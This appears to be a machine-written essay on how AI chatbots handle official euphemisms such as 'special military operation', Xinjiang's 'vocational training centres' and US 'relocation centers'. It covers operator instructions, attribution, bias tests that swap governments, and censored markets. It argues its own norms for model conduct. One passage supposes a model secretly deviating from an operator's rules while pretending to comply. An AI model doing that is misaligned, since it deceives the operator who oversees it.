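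The model should use the required phrase in the essay and leave out anything that signals distance from it, such as "so-called". Quotation marks or a remark about what foreigners call the war would be good practice in an encyclopedia, but here they could get a child into trouble. Any comment belongs outside the essay, where the student can delete it:

> "I used the term your teacher expects. It is the government's name for these events, and people in many other countries use different words. I can explain the difference if you want."

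This note avoids the word "war" because someone else might look at the student's phone. The student still learns from it that the term isn't neutral and that more information is available. If the student asks for it, the model should answer truthfully, in its own voice.

The essay can also avoid some false claims. If the teacher leaves the subject open, the model could suggest writing about a relative's service or the history of a particular city. These topics require the phrase but not a defence of the invasion. If the teacher asks why Ukraine attacked Russia, the model can draft what the school wants and tell the student separately that Russia invaded Ukraine.

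A model that writes the essay is helping to write propaganda, but the teacher who will read it already knows the official account, and a refusal would leave the student to face the risk alone. The model can't verify that the user is a student, but a user who lied would get a school essay that repeats what Russian state media publish every day, so the mistake would usually do little harm. This reasoning doesn't extend to a request for a thousand such essays to post online.

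### A ministry press release to translate

A faithful translation keeps the ministry's euphemisms, but finding an equally mild word in another language can be difficult. In *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of Turkish and English, annotators judged whether euphemisms in the two languages matched in function, meaning and use in context. According to its guidelines, the same word may be a euphemism in one sentence and literal in another. For example, "dismissed" can be a mild word for "fired" or just mean "rejected".

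Russian officials and news outlets often write *khlopok*, literally a clap or a pop, when something has exploded. "A clap occurred at the fuel depot" would puzzle an English reader, while "an explosion occurred" would remove the euphemism and make the ministry seem more candid than it was. A model could write "a loud bang" and add a note below the translation:

> "The original has *khlopok* ('pop' or 'clap'), a word that Russian officials often use for explosions."

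The note is useful to a journalist, who may want to quote the ministry's choice of word. Repeating it in each of two hundred press releases translated for a database would be a nuisance, and one note at the beginning would be enough.

After translating the ministry's statement, the model should return to its own vocabulary, because it is no longer speaking for the ministry. If the user asks, "So what happened at the depot?", the model should answer that the ministry reported a "loud bang" and add whatever other sources say about an explosion.

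### A question about the camps in Xinjiang

Someone asks, "What are the vocational training centres in Xinjiang?" The official name hides the fact that matters most, so the model should begin with a description:

> "They were guarded facilities where the Chinese government held large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims from 2017, mostly without trial. People inside were taught Mandarin and could not leave freely. The government calls them 'vocational education and training centres' and said in 2019 that all the trainees had graduated."

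There is strong evidence that people couldn't leave, though China denies it. In a 2017 directive that journalists later obtained, officials told staff to prevent escapes and keep doors double-locked. Former detainees have given similar accounts. The model can therefore say in its own voice that people couldn't leave, and attribute only the official name and the claim about graduation.

The answer includes the lessons because leaving them out would be selective in a different way. Someone who later learned that the camps had classrooms might reasonably wonder what else the model had omitted.

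A user who asks whether China committed genocide is asking about a classification. The model could say that the US government and several parliaments have used the word, that China rejects it, and that the United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's actions may amount to crimes against humanity. No international court has ruled on the accusation. A user who learns only that the matter is "disputed" would miss the difference between a parliament's vote, a UN report and a court's judgment.

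### An operator that orders a model to state a euphemism as fact

Operators can have good reasons to control vocabulary, so a model shouldn't treat every instruction about an official term as an attempt to deceive. Suppose a Chinese tourism agency runs a chatbot for foreign visitors. Its instructions could take several forms:

| Instruction | What the model does |
|---|---|
| "Use the official Chinese names of cities and ministries." | Adopts the names |
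| "Do not discuss politics." | Refuses political questions and says that the service doesn't cover them |
| "Always give the government's name for the facilities in Xinjiang." | Attributes the name and describes the facilities |
| "Say that the facilities are training centres, and never mention detention." | Declines to state this as fact |

Following the last instruction would mislead a visitor who asks whether one of the buildings was a prison, as the operator intends. The model should decline the term and, if the operator's other rules allow it, still answer the question.

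Here the difference between declining a term and refusing a task has practical consequences. If the visitor asks for directions to a museum beside a former camp, the model can give the directions without naming the camp at all. If the visitor asks for a history of the building, the model can write one in plain words, provided that the operator allows other wording. If the operator forbids any mention of detention, the model has no honest way to write the history. It should refuse that part and continue to help with the rest:

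> "I can't give you an accurate answer about that building on this service. I can still help with your route, and you can find its history elsewhere."

The model shouldn't pretend to follow the instruction while putting "detention camp" in the answer, because the agency would then unknowingly publish statements it had tried to prevent. Developers can avoid much of this conflict by stating in their terms of service that a model will limit the topics it discusses at an operator's request, but will not present a misleading description as fact.

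### Swapping the governments

A developer can check these answers by changing the government and keeping the facts the same. Liu and colleagues wrote their prompts this way. One prompt, which asked for an evidence-based report for local newspapers on a proposal about term lengths, named Rome and Milan in the foreign version and Greenville and Briarwood in the invented one. A test of vocabulary could describe the same camp under each government and give it an invented official name, such as "opportunity school", so that the model can't recognise a real case by its name.

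The US camps for people of Japanese ancestry are a real counterpart to the Xinjiang case. From 1942 the US government held about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, without trial in guarded camps that it called "relocation centers". Under the same procedure, a model should say that the government held people in guarded camps and attribute "relocation centers" to the officials who used the phrase. Many historians now avoid even the more familiar "internment", because in law it refers to holding foreigners from an enemy country. The answers about the two cases would differ in detail because the camps differed, but neither should use the official name as a description.

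Comparing how a model describes the wars in Ukraine and Iran is one way to check its consistency. If it writes that Russia is fighting a "war", it should use the same word for the United States and Iran, and attribute "military operation" to the Trump administration. Differences between the answers are a problem only when no relevant fact explains them. For example, the model can mention only in the Russian case that people have gone to prison for their choice of words, since Americans haven't. It can also write that Russia "invaded" and the United States "bombed" if that is what each country did.

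"Department of War" is a harder case. Models generally accept "Eswatini", the name that Swaziland's king gave the country in 2018, so rejecting "Department of War" requires a reason other than dislike of the president. American law still uses "Department of Defense", which is reason enough for now. If the law adopts the new name, models should accept it.

Models can fail this sort of test. Phan and colleagues cite work by Connor Huff and Caleb Lucas, who found that language models more readily classified hypothetical attacks as terrorism when the attackers were Muslim or right-wing than when they were Christian or left-wing. Phan and colleagues also warn that each biased choice may be defensible by itself, so the bias appears only across many answers. One pair of questions about two camps can therefore help find a problem, but it can't show that a model is fair. For that, a tester would need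 many pairs, several attempts at each, and versions in the languages users speak.

### Too many flags

If a chatbot commented on every official term, people would soon tire of it, and those who already knew the facts would find it patronising. For example, a Muscovite with a brother at the front already knows that "special military operation" refers to a war.

The procedure should produce fewer comments than this objection implies. Names rarely need one. A redescription needs one only if the fact it omits is relevant to the user's question, and then only once in a conversation. Someone who wants the opening hours of a museum at a former "relocation center" doesn't need an explanation of the phrase. In many answers, the model can avoid commenting by using plain words from the start.

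A vague flag is also worse than none. Phan and colleagues count phrases such as "It's a complex and sensitive issue" as evasion, and such phrases do not correct a false impression. In their tests, Anthropic's even-handedness instructions made Claude less helpful, and a developer who told a model only to "flag loaded language" might well get the same result.

The model will still sometimes tell people what they already know, because it can't see what they know. An informed reader can read a short clause in a second or two, but an uninformed reader could miss the main fact without it, so the model should include it when in doubt.

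### Attribution and false balance

"China calls them training centres, while critics call them detention camps" suggests that the two names are equally accurate, so it is less fair than it sounds. A government could exploit a rule of always attributing terms by inventing a name for everything it did.

Models should attribute labels but state well-established facts directly. For example, a model should state without attribution that guards in Xinjiang held people without trial. Writing "critics say that people could not leave" would present a documented fact as one side's opinion.

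Phan and colleagues list several ways attribution can favour a side, including the choice between "noted" and "claimed", quotation marks that express doubt, and unnamed "critics". "Calls" is a good verb for official terms because it reports a usage without endorsing or doubting it. The model should also name whoever uses the rival term, because "the UN human rights office" is much more informative than "critics".

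Some facts are uncertain, such as how many soldiers have died in an ongoing war. A model then has to attribute the competing figures, but it can also help readers tell a careful estimate from an invented number by explaining how each side counted and whether anyone else has checked.

### Plain words that sound partisan

A word that seems plain to a developer in San Francisco may sound hostile to a government's supporters. Walker found that American partisans trusted speakers who used their own side's phrases more than speakers who used non-partisan ones. A chatbot that says "war" or "guarded camp" will probably lose some trust among people who prefer the official term, even if those words are accurate.

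A developer can't avoid this problem entirely, but can respond to specific objections. Someone who thinks a word is unfair should be able to say what it wrongly implies. "Camp", for example, may make readers picture huts behind a fence, but many of the facilities in Xinjiang were converted schools or large buildings like prisons, so "guarded facilities" is better when the type of building matters. An objection that a word makes China look bad is not a good reason to change it, because an accurate description of detention without trial will usually do that too.

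Developers could also ask people outside the company to review a model's wording. Phan and colleagues suggest that models might follow the policy preferences of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people who deliberate together. A similar panel could point out implications that the developers had missed. It would work better for American disputes than for Xinjiang, where people can't speak freely about the camps. A panel on Chinese terms would have to include exiles, and the Chinese government would call it biased.

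### Serving or leaving a censored market

A company that follows this procedure in a country with strict censorship may lose its licence. Its users would then have only domestic chatbots, which might state the official euphemism as fact and also be worse at medicine or physics. On this view, a company helps people more by accepting a few required words than by leaving.

Google made a similar argument when it launched a censored search engine in China in 2006. It removed some results but told users on the page that it had. In 2010, after a cyberattack that it traced to China, it stopped censoring and redirected users to its Hong Kong site. Its share of the Chinese market then shrank, and Baidu dominated. Google kept to its principles by leaving, but this probably didn't give the average Chinese user more information.

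Google's notice suggests that a company could let its chatbot leave out a subject, provided it says so, but not state a falsehood about it. The Oversight Board recommends this kind of disclosure for restricted answers. With disclosure, users know that something is missing and still get help with everything else. A chatbot that states "these are vocational training centres" as fact gives users a false belief and no reason to look further.

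A foreign chatbot that repeats an official phrase can make it more believable, even if every domestic chatbot already uses it, because users may take the repetition for independent confirmation. A Chinese user who distrusts Baidu and gets the same answer from an American company's chatbot would have some reason to conclude that the official account was true.

A company could therefore stay as long as the government lets it omit subjects openly, and leave if the government requires its model to assert a misleading description in its own voice. The hardest case is in between, when a government permits silence but forbids the company to explain it. Even then, "I can't answer that here" is better than a euphemism. Whether the company should stay depends on how much the service still helps people, how many subjects the government has closed, and what user data the company must hand over. A chatbot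 that gives good medical advice but reports political questions to the police would be hard to defend, however careful its wording.

Companies that leave can still help the people who remain by releasing an open-weight model. The model keeps working on a user's own computer, and no regulator can add a filter to that copy. It helps only people who have suitable hardware and can download it safely, and the quality of its wording depends on its training.
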